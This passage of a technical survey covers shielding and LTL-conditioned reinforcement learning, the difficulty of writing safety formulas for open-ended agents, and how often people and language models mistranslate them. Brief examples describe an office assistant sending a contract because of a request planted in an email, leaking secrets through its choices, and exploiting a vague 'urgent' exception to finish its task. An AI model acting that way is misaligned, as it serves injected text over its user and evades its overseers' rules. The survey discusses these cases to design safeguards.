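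*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a probabilistic shield that uses noisy sensor readings to adjust the agent's policy toward safer actions, rather than sorting actions into safe and unsafe. The learning algorithm can take this adjustment into account during training. However, Reed and Lahijanian point out that computing guarantees beyond a single step is intractable with this model.

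One shield for a whole group of agents can become too large, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Separate shields are smaller but can be overcautious. For example, a robot's shield may block it from entering an area that another robot is about to leave, because the shield has no information about the other robot's plans.

In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) merge the shields of robots that come close together and split them when the robots move apart. Each shield covers only the states reachable in the next few steps. If all the robots gather in one place, the method needs a single large shield. Robots that start without a model first learn one by taking random actions, and no shield protects them during this stage.

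### Learned models on new tasks

A correct model stays correct when only the instructions change. But if the agent has to learn the model, its tasks determine where it goes and so what data it collects. For example, a robot that has always fetched things from the kitchen may have a good model of the kitchen floor but almost no data about the cellar stairs.

Brorholt and colleagues observed a related effect within a single task. States that the agent visited often had narrow probability ranges, so the robust shield rated them as safer than unfamiliar ones. In the aircraft simulation, the shield then kept the agent on an imperfect route it had found early, even though a safer one might have existed. Most of the model's improvement came from the first 1,000 training runs, after which the agent mainly refined its estimates for states it already visited.

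What happens when a new task leads the agent somewhere unfamiliar depends on how the shield treats missing data.

| Source of the model | Treatment of unfamiliar situations | Likely result on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probabilities, robust version | Assumes the worst in a wide range | Blocked actions and unfinished tasks |
| Inferred automaton | Treats untried actions as safe | Violations until the shield learns |
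| Continuous dynamics with error bounds | Widens the error bounds | Blocked actions and unfinished tasks |
| Learned simulation | Predicts as usual, perhaps wrongly | Risks the shield may not detect |

When breaking a rule would be serious, the methods that grow more cautious are clearly preferable. Users can see that something is wrong when a task is left unfinished, but they get no warning that a shield is overconfident before an accident happens.

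Some learned models can be reused in new environments. Jansen and colleagues recorded how ghosts behave in small mazes and used the results to build shields for other mazes, including larger ones. They described the player's position relative to each ghost, such as near or far and north or south, so the model did not depend on a particular maze's layout. The aim of the game stayed the same, so this is evidence of transfer to new mazes but not to new kinds of task. The transfer also relies on the ghosts behaving alike in every maze.

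Engineers can also collect data without reference to any task. Reed and Lahijanian's samples can come from the whole region in which the system may operate, so their error bounds can cover places that no task has yet required the system to visit. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and six variables required 51,450 cells. For a household robot, engineers could cover a few quantities this way, such as speed and battery charge, but not everything the robot might encounter in a home.

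## Putting the safety rule inside the task formula

A shield keeps the safety specification apart from the task. The main alternative puts goals and prohibitions into one LTL formula and trains a single policy to carry out any such formula. For example, "go to a red zone and then to a green one, and never enter a blue one" becomes

F(*red* ∧ F *green*) ∧ G ¬*blue*.

The policy receives the formula and its observations as input. Developers train it on many formulas and hope that it will also satisfy formulas it was not trained on. No other component checks its actions, so the agent has to learn to avoid blue zones just as it learns to find red ones.

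The approach suits prohibitions that belong to a single task. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smart-home agent that must open the living-room window but stay out of the living room until the stove is off, a rule that designers could hardly have written in advance.

### Early formula-conditioned agents

In 2020, Kuo and colleagues trained a small neural network for each proposition and each operator, then connected these networks in the shape of the formula. LTL2Action replaced these networks with a single policy. After every step, it rewrites the formula with the method used to build a shield's automaton. In the example, the formula becomes F *green* ∧ G ¬*blue* once the agent has visited a red zone. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that the best policy that sees only the current state and the remaining formula gets as much reward as the best policy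 that sees the whole history.

The agent earns +1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false, and the run ends in both cases. A violation therefore lowers the average reward, but more frequent success can make up for it. Suppose a short route succeeds 90% of the time and breaks the rule 10% of the time, while a careful route never breaks the rule but runs out of time in a quarter of runs. The short route has the higher average reward, 0.8 compared with 0.75, so training steers the agent toward it.

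An agent with the example formula would also never earn the +1, because no finite run can make the permanent prohibition G ¬*blue* true. Jackermeier and colleagues point out this problem for formulas of this kind. Many test formulas in this line of work use "until" instead, as in ¬*blue* U *green*, which prohibits entering blue zones only until the agent reaches a green one.

*In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2021) also penalises violations and explicitly does not aim for strict safety guarantees. Its agents could step on grass despite the instruction "avoid grass until you reach an axe or a sword" and still complete the task.

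Another question was how much of the formula the policy should consider at once. Vaezipoor and colleagues describe two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. An agent told to visit blue and then red must choose the room with the red square at the start. An agent that considered only the next goal succeeded in half of the tasks.

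DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate introduced in 2025, gives the policy a sequence of steps, each with something to reach and something to avoid. It takes the sequence from a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads infinite traces and accepts those that pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Unlike LTL2Action, DeepLTL can therefore handle endless tasks such as patrolling.

### How GenZ-LTL works

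Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, went back to single steps but changed how the agent learns to avoid things. Their method, GenZ-LTL, also starts from a Büchi automaton. Take the formula

¬*yellow* U (*blue* ∧ (¬*magenta* U *green*)),

in a world where zones of different colours do not overlap. Its automaton gives the following steps.

| Progress so far | Reach | Avoid |
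|---|---|---|
| Start | blue | yellow |
| Blue zone visited | green | magenta |
| Green zone visited | nothing more | nothing more |

During training, the algorithm draws single steps at random from all feasible combinations of "reach" and "avoid". A long formula is then a longer series of the kinds of steps it trained on, whereas DeepLTL can be given sequences longer than any in its training.

The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target. A separate safety signal *h* is −1 while the agent stays out of the forbidden zones and 1 when it enters one. From these signals a neural network learns the reachability value, the highest value that *h* will take from a given state onward under the current policy:

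V_h(*s*) = max over *t* of *h*(*sₜ*), with *s₀* = *s*.

If V_h(*s*) is at most 0, the agent never enters a forbidden zone. The feasible set contains every state from which some policy can achieve this. In feasible states, the policy should reach the target as quickly as it can, subject to V_h ≤ 0. In all other states, it should make V_h as small as possible. Reaching the target can therefore never offset an avoidable violation, whereas it could under the +1 and −1 rewards.

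The feasible set corresponds to a shield's winning region, but it is learned from experience rather than computed from a model. The algorithm therefore replaces the constraint with a penalty whose weight depends on the state and grows where the policy still breaks the rule. Training aims to enforce the avoid part, which Guo and colleagues call a hard constraint, but the finished policy may still violate it.

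GenZ-LTL also simplifies what the policy observes. In one of the test environments, a robot has a distance sensor for each colour of zone. The algorithm reduces these readings to two distances, one to the target colour and one to the nearest forbidden zone of any colour, so "avoid blue" and "avoid yellow" become the same problem for the policy.

When a formula can be satisfied in several ways, the agent picks the step with the best balance of estimated reward and danger. If it has not finished that step after a set time, it tries another. For example, Guo and colleagues told the robot to avoid yellow until it reached either a magenta zone or a place where blue and green overlap, in a layout with no such overlap. After failing to find one, the robot could switch to magenta while still avoiding yellow, whereas agents trained with the older methods tended to get stuck.

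### Results on unseen formulas

Guo and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. LetterWorld is a 7-by-7 grid with 12 letters, each in two random cells. In ZoneEnv, a robot accelerates and steers among randomly placed zones of four colours. Guo and colleagues trained each method five times from different random seeds and ran each resulting policy 100 times per formula. A run succeeded if it satisfied the whole formula, including its prohibitions.

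The table gives averages over four of the harder unseen formulas in each environment. RAD-embeddings is an older method that gives the policy a learned summary of the automaton.

| Method | LetterWorld: success | LetterWorld: violations | ZoneEnv: success | ZoneEnv: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-embeddings | 82% | 7% | 70% | 0% |
| DeepLTL | 76% | 1% | 87% | 3% |
| GenZ-LTL | 95% | 0% | 98% | 1% |

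RAD-embeddings had almost no violations in ZoneEnv but left 30% of the tasks unfinished.

The ZoneEnv averages also make avoidance look easier than it was. Three of the four formulas have the form "eventually …", which no finite run can violate, because an agent that enters the wrong zone can go back and start the sequence again. The fourth requires the robot to reach blue before entering any magenta or yellow zone, then yellow before entering any green one, and so on. Entering a forbidden zone during these stages violates the formula permanently. GenZ-LTL violated this formula in 1% of runs, DeepLTL in 12% and LTL2Action in 49%.

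The endless tasks are closer to a permanent safety specification, because each contains a rule of the form G ¬*p*. Guo and colleagues ran them for ten times the length of a training run, or 10,000 steps in ZoneEnv.

| Endless task in ZoneEnv | Forbidden throughout | Violations, GenZ-LTL | Violations, DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep visiting blue and green | yellow, magenta | 7% | 39% |
| Keep visiting blue, yellow and green | magenta | 3% | 38% |
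| Reach yellow and stay there | green, blue, magenta | 3% | 13% |

GenZ-LTL is clearly safer, although its small risks would add up over longer runs. In LetterWorld, it had no violations in 500 runs on the endless tasks. Even if those runs were independent, the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

Avoidance became less reliable when Guo and colleagues replaced the simple robot with a four-legged one that has to coordinate eight joints. On the formula with the unforgiving early stages, GenZ-LTL's violation rate rose from 1% to 8%, although it still succeeded in 89% of runs. DeepLTL never completed the formula with this robot and had violations in 39% of runs.

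In another test, Guo and colleagues added colours that the agent had not seen in training. With up to ten colours in total, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 91–96% of runs and had violations in 2–3%. This transfer works only when the agent senses new colours in the same way as the old ones. A rule about speed, for example, would need a different sensor reading, and Guo and colleagues consider transfer to such rules an open problem.

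### When one step spoils the next

GenZ-LTL has the same weakness as the agent at the locking doors. Jackermeier and colleagues showed this using a version of ZoneEnv in which all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. A robot told to visit both colours, in any order, must visit green first. GenZ-LTL did so in 51% of runs, about the rate expected from choosing at random.

StructLTL, the paper's proposed method, had a 95% success rate. It describes each step with two short Boolean formulas, one for what to reach and one for what to avoid. Suppose a step is complete when the true propositions are {*a*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *d*} or {*a*, *b*, *d*}. DeepLTL treats these as four separate cases, while StructLTL reduces them to *a* ∧ ¬*c*. An attention mechanism, which lets a neural network weigh parts of its input by relevance, then adjusts the current step to account for later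 ones.

Jackermeier and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and tested each policy on 512 runs per formula. On three formulas from their main test in which the order of purple and green can matter, StructLTL succeeded in 92–94% of runs, DeepLTL in 78–89% and GenZ-LTL in 49–65%. The short formulas also helped the agent combine what it had learned. In a simulated warehouse, the agents trained on combinations of at most two propositions and were then tested on combinations of three, such as holding a crate and a vase in region A. Across six such tasks, StructLTL's success rates were 77–97% and DeepLTL's were 4–78%.

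StructLTL's training objective does not put safety first as GenZ-LTL's does. It returns to rewards of +1 and −1, which lets success compensate for violations. Even so, its violation rates were generally lower than those of the other methods.

GenZ-LTL considers one step at a time, which could also weaken its constraint. A robot might complete its current step by entering a blue zone at full speed, and then be unable to stop before a zone that the next step forbids. A correct shield for a permanent rule would slow the robot in time.

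*PlatoLTL* (2026) extends formula-conditioned training in another direction, to propositions with parameters.

### Learning what the propositions mean

All these agents rely on a known labelling function. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to recognise the propositions from images while the policy was learning. The agent has no image labels, only the formula and the final reward of +1 or −1.

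For each training run, the algorithm passes the network's outputs through the automaton for the formula to predict the reward. If the network labels lava as an apple, the automaton may predict no penalty in a run that ended with a reward of −1. The algorithm uses the difference between the predicted and actual rewards to correct the network. Several wrong interpretations might fit one formula, but far fewer would fit 10,000 training formulas that share the same propositions.

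The results below are average returns over five seeds with 1,000 runs each. All the tasks require the agent to avoid one thing throughout. "Longer" tasks have longer sequences of goals than those in training. The last column is for LTL2Action with the correct labels.

| Environment | Tasks | Kuo and colleagues' method | Learned labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft-like grid | As in training | 0.031 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
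| Minecraft-like grid | Longer | −0.016 | 0.767 | 0.745 |
| FlatWorld, continuous motion | As in training | −0.012 | −0.008 | 0.002 |
| FlatWorld, continuous motion | Longer | −0.250 | −0.207 | −0.175 |

The return is the share of successes minus the share of violations, so a return of 0.990 means violations in at most 0.5% of runs. In the grid, learned labels worked about as well as correct ones. In FlatWorld, every method failed, and on the longer tasks the agent with learned labels broke the rule in at least 20.7% of runs. The learned labels were more than 95% accurate, and replacing them with correct ones barely helped, so the main obstacle was learning to act on the rule.

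Pannacci and colleagues also found that the network learned its labels faster on tasks with a prohibition, because each violation provides information. The agent therefore learns to recognize lava partly by entering it, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

### Comparison with a separate shield

A formula-conditioned policy needs no model of the environment, which is a large advantage when engineers cannot describe it exactly. But the policy needs a lot of practice, including runs in which it breaks the safety rule. Guo and colleagues trained each method for 15 million steps, and a run ended when the agent entered a forbidden zone.

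The policy can also plan around a prohibition from the start, because the prohibition is part of its input. An agent that has never learned the rule may head for a forbidden zone, and its shield can only stop it at the edge. Reed and colleagues' spacecraft agent needed far fewer interventions from the same shield when its training reward included the safety rules.

Logical conflicts are easier to detect when the goal and the rule are in one formula. The automaton for F *red* ∧ G ¬*red* has no accepting run, so the software can reject the instruction before the robot moves. This check cannot detect that the only path to the red zone leads through a forbidden blue one. In that case, GenZ-LTL tries its options and eventually reports failure, which does not prove the task was impossible.

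The main disadvantage is that violations become rare instead of impossible. A correct shield guarantees safety for every policy and every instruction. A formula-conditioned agent's safety depends on how one policy responds to each new formula, and a rule the user forgets to include has no effect. Designers can prevent this omission by automatically adding their permanent rules to every instruction, but safety still depends on the agent obeying them.

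Statistics can narrow this gap. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, sample some tasks, run a trained policy several times on each and compute a lower limit on the share of new tasks on which the policy will perform well enough. The limit accounts for the small number of tasks and of runs on each. Their method makes no assumptions about how the policy was trained, and they tested it on DeepLTL in ZoneEnv, among other cases.

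Such a certificate is much weaker than a proof. Even if a policy were known to meet the requirement on every one of 250 sampled tasks, we could conclude with 99% confidence only that it meets the requirement on at least 98.2% of tasks. New tasks must also come from the same distribution as the sample, and a user can easily break this condition with an unusual request.

Schnitzer and colleagues certified success in ZoneEnv, but their method works less well for permanent rules. For runs without a time limit, it requires a measure that cannot get worse as the run continues. "Has reached the goal" qualifies, but "has broken no rule so far" does not, because the agent may still break one later. Engineers could therefore use this method to certify a safety rule only for runs of a fixed length.

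### Using both together

Engineers could in principle combine a shield with a formula-conditioned policy. The shield would enforce the designers' permanent rules, while the policy would handle the user's goals and any prohibitions that apply only to the current task. The policy's formula should also include the permanent rules, so that the policy plans to satisfy them and the shield rarely has to intervene.

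None of the formula-conditioned agents described above ran behind a shield, but some of the parts needed to build one that does already exist. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* wraps the shield around the environment, so it works regardless of how the policy represents its task. In a grid with slippery ground near lava, agents behind such a shield learned early to earn high rewards with few violations. An agent without one also learned the task reasonably well but broke the rule throughout training. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that its shield allows every policy that is safe under the worst-case probabilities, so it would not interfere with a formula-conditioned policy that had really learned the rule.

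*RECREG* (2026) trains one policy for the task and a second one for safety, which takes over when the agent leaves the set of states the algorithm currently estimates to be safe. The safety rules can depend on the past, as in LTL, but the task policy maximises an ordinary reward instead of following a formula. The estimates can be wrong early in training, so the agent may still take some unsafe actions.

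For ZoneEnv, engineers would have to model the robot's momentum. They would also have to replace or adjust unsafe actions, because a list of allowed actions does not suit continuous steering, and handle steps that the shield makes impossible. GenZ-LTL's time limit could help with those steps. If the shield kept the robot away from a blue zone, the robot would eventually time out on that step and try another way to satisfy the formula.

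## Why safety is hard to write down for open-ended tasks

Shields and formula-conditioned policies start from a formula that someone has already written. Writing the formula was easy in most experiments so far, because the rules concerned battery charge, lava or coloured zones. A household robot or an office assistant can cause harm in far more ways, many of them in tasks its designers never imagined. LTL cannot express some of these harms, and people and language models often write the wrong formula for those it can express.

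### Harms without a proposition

An LTL formula can forbid only what its propositions describe. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a monitor for robots that take their plans from a language model. Its rules can use seven kinds of proposition: where the robot is, whether an object is switched on, open, held or touched, and whether one object is on or in another. With these, a designer can require the robot to stay in the kitchen while the stove is on:

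G(*stoveon* → *inkitchen*).

But none of the seven describes heat, so the designer cannot directly forbid putting a hot pan on a plastic tray. A ban on all pans would stop the robot from putting a clean one there. The designer could instead build a substitute from the available facts, requiring any pan that has stood on a lit stove to go into the sink before it goes on the tray:

G((*panonstove* ∧ *stoveon*) → (¬*panontray* W *paninsink*)).

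This is a safety property, and a shield could enforce it. However, it doesn't cover a pan that comes out of the oven, and a pan that spent a second in an empty sink would pass.

Designers can write rules only for harms they have thought of. Suppose a user tells the robot to get the bathroom really clean, and it mixes bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, which releases toxic gas. If no rule forbids mixing them, the shield permits every step. The run still counts as conformant, because the conformance rate covers only the encoded rules.

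A broader proposition would close such gaps. The formula G ¬*harm* is right for every task, but it is useless until someone builds a labelling function that recognises harm. Narrower propositions are easier to detect, but they leave out more kinds of harm.

Even when a suitable proposition exists, software still has to connect it with the words people use. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested the steps of translation separately. Existing systems were good at finding the relevant phrases and translating the logic around them, but they struggled to match the phrases to facts about a particular environment. In one test sentence, for example, "the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to be matched to the proposition about a wine glass.

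Yang and colleagues' system makes this match by choosing the most similar entry in a fixed list of objects. If the list has no entry for bleach, the closest match might be dish soap, and the resulting rule would be well-formed but would not protect anyone from the bleach. They leave open-vocabulary propositions to future work.

### Acts that are harmful in one task and required in another

A rule that the robot must never hold a knife, G ¬*knife*, prevents knife accidents but also stops the robot from chopping carrots. Designers can narrow it by adding circumstances that the robot can observe:

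G ¬(*knife* ∧ *childnear*).

Now the robot can chop carrots when no child is near, and the rule still doesn't depend on the instruction. But the rule stops the robot from bringing a cake knife to a birthday party and lets it cut through a lamp cord in an empty room.

Sometimes no observable circumstance helps. If an office assistant emails a contract to an outside address, this may be a leak or exactly what the user wanted. The file and the recipient can be the same in both cases, and only the request differs. Designers can add a proposition for that:

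G(*sendout* → *requested*).

The formula is the same for every task, but its labelling function has to interpret the instruction.

| Instruction | The assistant emails the contract to the client. Did the user request it? |
|---|---|
| "Send the signed contract to the client." | Yes |
| "Get this deal moving." | Unclear |
| "Summarise my inbox", where one message asks for the contract | No |

In the last case, the assistant has just read a request for the contract, but the request did not come from the user. The labelling function must distinguish such a request from one made by the user. It may also have to depend on who the user is, since an employee may be allowed to send a contract that a visitor may not.

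Including *requested* in the formula weakens the main argument for separate rules. A shield's guarantee covers new tasks because the proof never uses the instruction. Once the formula depends on *requested*, the guarantee holds only if the labelling function interprets each new instruction correctly. That function would probably be another language model, which could misinterpret the unfamiliar requests that worry designers most.

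Designers can avoid interpretation by making permission a recorded event. In G(*sendout* → *approved*), the proposition *approved* is true only if the user has pressed a button to approve this particular message. The rule is then as reliable as the rule about reading accounts only after login. But it interrupts the user for every message, and a user who sees many requests may start approving them without reading them. It therefore makes sense to require approval for acts that are hard or impossible to undo and to rely on a fallible judge for the rest.

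### Harms that no single run reveals

Suppose an office assistant can read a confidential file that records whether a company will close a branch. An outsider asks when the manager is free to meet. The manager is free on both Friday and Monday, so the assistant can truthfully offer either day. There are four possible runs, because the file can say that the branch will close or that it won't, and in each case the assistant can offer Friday or Monday.

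| | Assistant offers Friday | Assistant offers Monday |
|---|---|---|
| The branch will close | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| The branch will stay open | Run 3 | Run 4 |

An assistant that always offers Friday produces runs 1 and 3, and one that always offers Monday produces runs 2 and 4. Neither reveals anything about the file, so a rule that allows both must accept all four runs. But then the rule also accepts an assistant that offers Friday if the branch will close and Monday if it will stay open. Anyone who knows this pattern can tell from the reply whether the branch will close.

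An LTL formula accepts or rejects one trace at a time, so it cannot forbid this leak without also forbidding harmless behaviour. Preventing the leak requires that the outsider see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the secret. The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call requirements on sets of traces *hyperproperties*, and this one is known as non-interference. Equal treatment is another hyperproperty. If a hiring assistant rejects an applicant, the rejection may look reasonable on its own, and the problem appears only when the same application succeeds under a different name.

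An extension of LTL called HyperLTL can compare traces. A simple version of non-interference for any two traces π and π′ is

∀π ∀π′: G(*in*(π) = *in*(π′)) → G(*out*(π) = *out*(π′)),

where *in* stands for everything the assistant receives except the secret, and *out* for everything the outsider sees.

Writing the formula doesn't make it enforceable, because a shield observes only one run, which doesn't show what the assistant would have replied if the file had been different. Engineers can test for a leak by running the assistant twice in a test environment, with a different version of the file each time. If its behaviour is deterministic, a difference in the replies proves a leak, but identical replies don't rule one out. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its replies can differ without a leak, and engineers would have to compare many runs of each version.

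For enforcement, designers can use a stricter rule about single traces:

G(*readsecret* → G ¬*sendout*).

One possible rule is that the assistant may send nothing to outsiders once it has opened the confidential file. This is a safety property, so a shield can enforce it. The rule prevents the leak as long as opening the file is the only way to learn the secret and messages are the only way to pass it on. But it also blocks a thank-you note, and it makes it impossible to do any task that needs both the file and an outside message.

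### How a safety rule becomes an errand

One of the rules in Yang and colleagues' experiments requires a robot to enter the living room before the bathroom. In other words, it must not enter the bathroom before the living room. There are two obvious ways to write this in LTL:

¬*bathroom* W *livingroom*

¬*bathroom* U *livingroom*.

Suppose the robot is in the hallway and a user asks it to switch off the oven. It goes to the kitchen, switches off the oven and stays there.

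| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 and all later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | hallway | kitchen | kitchen |
| *bathroom* | false | false | false |
| *livingroom* | false | false | false |

The version with W holds because the robot never enters the bathroom, but the version with U fails because it requires *livingroom* to be true at some step, and it never is. The two formulas differ only on runs like this one, in which the robot enters neither room. Both hold if the robot enters the living room first, and both fail if it enters the bathroom first.

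As with the login rule, U adds a liveness property, here F *livingroom*, which is a task. The user asked only about the oven, but the formula also requires the robot to visit the living room.

Unlike a shield that only blocks actions, Yang and colleagues' monitor can enforce this extra task, because it also checks the whole run when the robot tries to stop. Under the version with U, the monitor would not let the robot finish after switching off the oven until the robot had visited the living room. If the living-room door were locked, the robot could never finish, although it had done nothing dangerous.

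Both versions appear in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. A diagram translates "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with U, while the worked examples given to the language model use W for sentences of this kind. One of those examples contains a different mistake. The English sentence forbids the robot to go to B if it hasn't picked up A, but the formula is

¬*holdA* W *atB*,

which forbids picking up A before reaching B. A robot that follows the English rule and then goes to B breaks the formula.

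Some lists of safety rules include errands on purpose. In one demonstration, a robot delivering a book had ten "safety constraints", five of which had the form G(*p* → F *q*), such as visiting the television after putting the book on the shelf. These five are liveness properties, and the monitor did not let the robot stop until it had carried some mail to the office table and visited the television and a statue.

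Designers can use software to test whether each formula expresses a safety property and reject those that don't. This test would catch U used in place of W, but not the swapped propositions, because ¬*holdA* W *atB* is also a safety property, though not the intended one.

### How often people write the wrong formula

*Little Tricky Logic* grew out of a research talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed. In the study, people translated short rules between English and LTL, in both directions. The rules concerned three coloured lights or, in the last group, a toy locomotive.

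| Group | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always" (G). For a safety rule, this is about as bad as having no rule. G ¬*knife* forbids the robot from ever holding a knife, while ¬*knife* alone forbids it only at step 0.

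Another mistake caught researchers as well as students. To say that a light is on in exactly one step, they wrote that it is eventually on and then always off afterwards. Applied to an assistant that must pay an invoice exactly once, this becomes

F(*pay* ∧ X G ¬*pay*).

An assistant that pays five times satisfies the formula, because after the fifth payment it never pays again. To forbid a second payment, the designer needs G(*pay* → X G ¬*pay*), which applies to every payment, including the first.

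These error rates probably overstate how often a careful designer would make mistakes. The study used questions that had produced many errors in an earlier round, and participants answered without software that could check what their formulas meant. However, the rules were short, and longer ones are easier to get wrong.

### How often language models translate correctly

Language models can write the formulas instead. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that leading models produce well-formed LTL more than 90% of the time but often get the meaning wrong. The studies behind that figure concern translation in general rather than safety rules for agents. The survey also gives two much lower figures for correct meaning, 24.8% and 34.2%, but these are not about LTL.

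*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models turn descriptions of planning problems, such as stacking blocks, into a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced a well-formed problem in 96.1% of cases and a solvable one in 94.4%, but one that matched the description in only 24.8%. In about 70% of cases, planning software could have found a valid plan for the wrong problem. The survey gives 34.2% as the best result for a model with additional training on such problems.

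Older models did even worse on some LTL tests. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and two other models of its generation wrote formulas with the right meaning in 7–15% of cases. The paper's own system reached 27.8%, although 93.7% of its formulas were well-formed.

Newer models do much better. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), Bayat, Ozay and colleagues generated 897 different formulas at random and turned them into English with fixed rules. Three language models then reworded the sentences. A translation back into a formula counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated about 69% correctly when its prompt included examples. It did worse on formulas with more parts or more deeply nested time operators. Its success rate was 48% when the propositions stood for a robot's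 presence in coloured regions and the sentences read like instructions.

Some of the errors were in the English. Bayat and colleagues inspected the reworded sentences that no model had translated correctly, and rewrote 29.3% of all the reworded sentences. This raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results, using the same standard of equivalence on three sets of robot instructions. The table compares the best general model in each test.

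| Test | Model | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Random formulas with abstract propositions (Bayat and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
| Instructions about coloured regions (Bayat and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Nested formulas about colours (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% |
| Instructions to visit places and move objects (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% |
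| Commands for a mine rover (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% |

GPT-6 Astra scored within three percentage points of Claude Opus 5.5 on each of the last three tests. The 74% is for sentences from Bayat and colleagues' data, so models have probably improved since the 48% result, although the test sentences and prompts differed.

The mine rover had a fixed list of 36 propositions, and its commands combined up to three requirements from eleven families of patterns. Most safety rules are probably closer to these commands than to random formulas. Even so, errors add up over a list of rules. A model that had a 97.2% chance of translating each rule correctly, its exact score on the rover test, would get all ten rules in a list right only about 75% of the time, assuming independent errors.

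A high score on these tests also doesn't show that a model can translate safety rules, because the tests consist mainly of tasks. Schön and colleagues use U for "avoid this until you reach that", and they note that the older pattern collection by Dwyer and colleagues used weak until (W). U makes sense for a task because the robot is supposed to reach its goal. But a model that answered with W would lose marks on this test, and one that had learned the test's convention would turn the bathroom rule into a task the robot must complete.

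### Checking formulas instead of writing them

Yang and colleagues have experts check each formula before the robot uses it, because their robots broke more rules with unchecked formulas. They cite *Little Tricky Logic* as showing that even experts find checking a formula easier than writing one. Participants in that study made fewer errors translating LTL into English than English into LTL, which gives the claim some support. But the two tasks used different questions, and *Little Tricky Logic* leaves open whether reading is easier in general.

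People also confused U with W mostly when reading formulas. This mistake appeared in 34 of 427 answers to the reading questions but only 2 of 398 answers to the writing questions, perhaps because the writing questions gave less occasion for it. Someone who reads U as W would mistake ¬*bathroom* U *livingroom* for the intended safety rule and approve it.

Bayat and colleagues' system lets users check a formula without knowing any logic. It translates the formula back into English using fixed rules and asks the user to confirm the result. They have not yet measured how well this works. One weakness is that the system translates U as "until", which in everyday English doesn't settle whether the second event has to happen. For the bathroom rule, the user would read something like "the robot is not in the bathroom until it is in the living room", which fits both formulas.

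Showing the user an example run would be a better check. Software can compare two candidate formulas, find a run that satisfies only one, and describe it to the user: "The robot goes to the kitchen and never enters the living room or the bathroom. Is that acceptable?" Anyone who knows what the rule is for can answer. The method only helps if the right alternative is one of the two formulas, so it works best for known confusions, such as between U and W.

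### Reusing a short list of rules

One set of safety rules serves every task, so designers need to translate it into temporal logic only once. Several experts can review a list of twenty rules and test each one on example runs, which would be impossible for thousands of user requests. Translation errors are therefore less of a problem for safety rules than for tasks, although any that reviewers miss affect every task.

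Designers can also reuse formula patterns. Schön and colleagues collected nine, such as "avoid" and "avoid until", mostly from earlier catalogues. In one of their translators, a small model answers fixed questions about a sentence, such as whether it forbids a place and which one, and software puts the answers into a template, so every resulting formula is well-formed. The translator correctly translated 80% of the instructions about places and objects and 95% of the rover commands.

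A catalogue works only for rules that fit its patterns. Eight of the patterns covered 674 of the 678 instructions about places and objects. One of the four exceptions was a rule against being at a certain house while carrying a certain bottle. That rule has the same form as the rule against holding a knife near a child, so a catalogue for safety rules would need to include a pattern for it.

### Asking questions and using written policies

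Dialogue can resolve an ambiguity before it leads to a wrong formula. For the bathroom rule, one question is enough: "Must the robot visit the living room even if it never needs the bathroom?" *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes several systems that ask users to clarify unclear requirements. According to the survey, errors in meaning still persist when requirements are new or ambiguous, and no study has brought the error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. The survey rates the evidence for most of its main conclusions as very weak, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

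A dialogue can also help only if someone notices there is something to ask. A user who has never thought about mixing bleach and ammonia will not mention it, and a translator that works from the user's sentence has no reason to ask about it.

Many workplaces have written policies that designers can start from, such as rules on refunds or on who may approve a payment. These policies often state who may do what and list the exceptions. The organisation's software may already record the relevant events, such as an approval, which makes them easy to use as propositions. This fits customer service and office work better than housework, since few families have written rules for hazards such as knives.

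Someone still has to translate the policy, and the survey describes automatic extraction of rules from regulatory documents as being at an early stage. Policies also use words that leave room for judgement. If a policy allows an employee to skip an approval in urgent cases, a designer can write

G(*pay* → (*approved* ∨ *urgent*)),

but the policy may not define "urgent", and an agent that wants to finish its task could benefit from a generous interpretation. The labelling function for *urgent* should therefore not depend on the agent's own account of the situation.

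## Temporal rules for robots directed by language models

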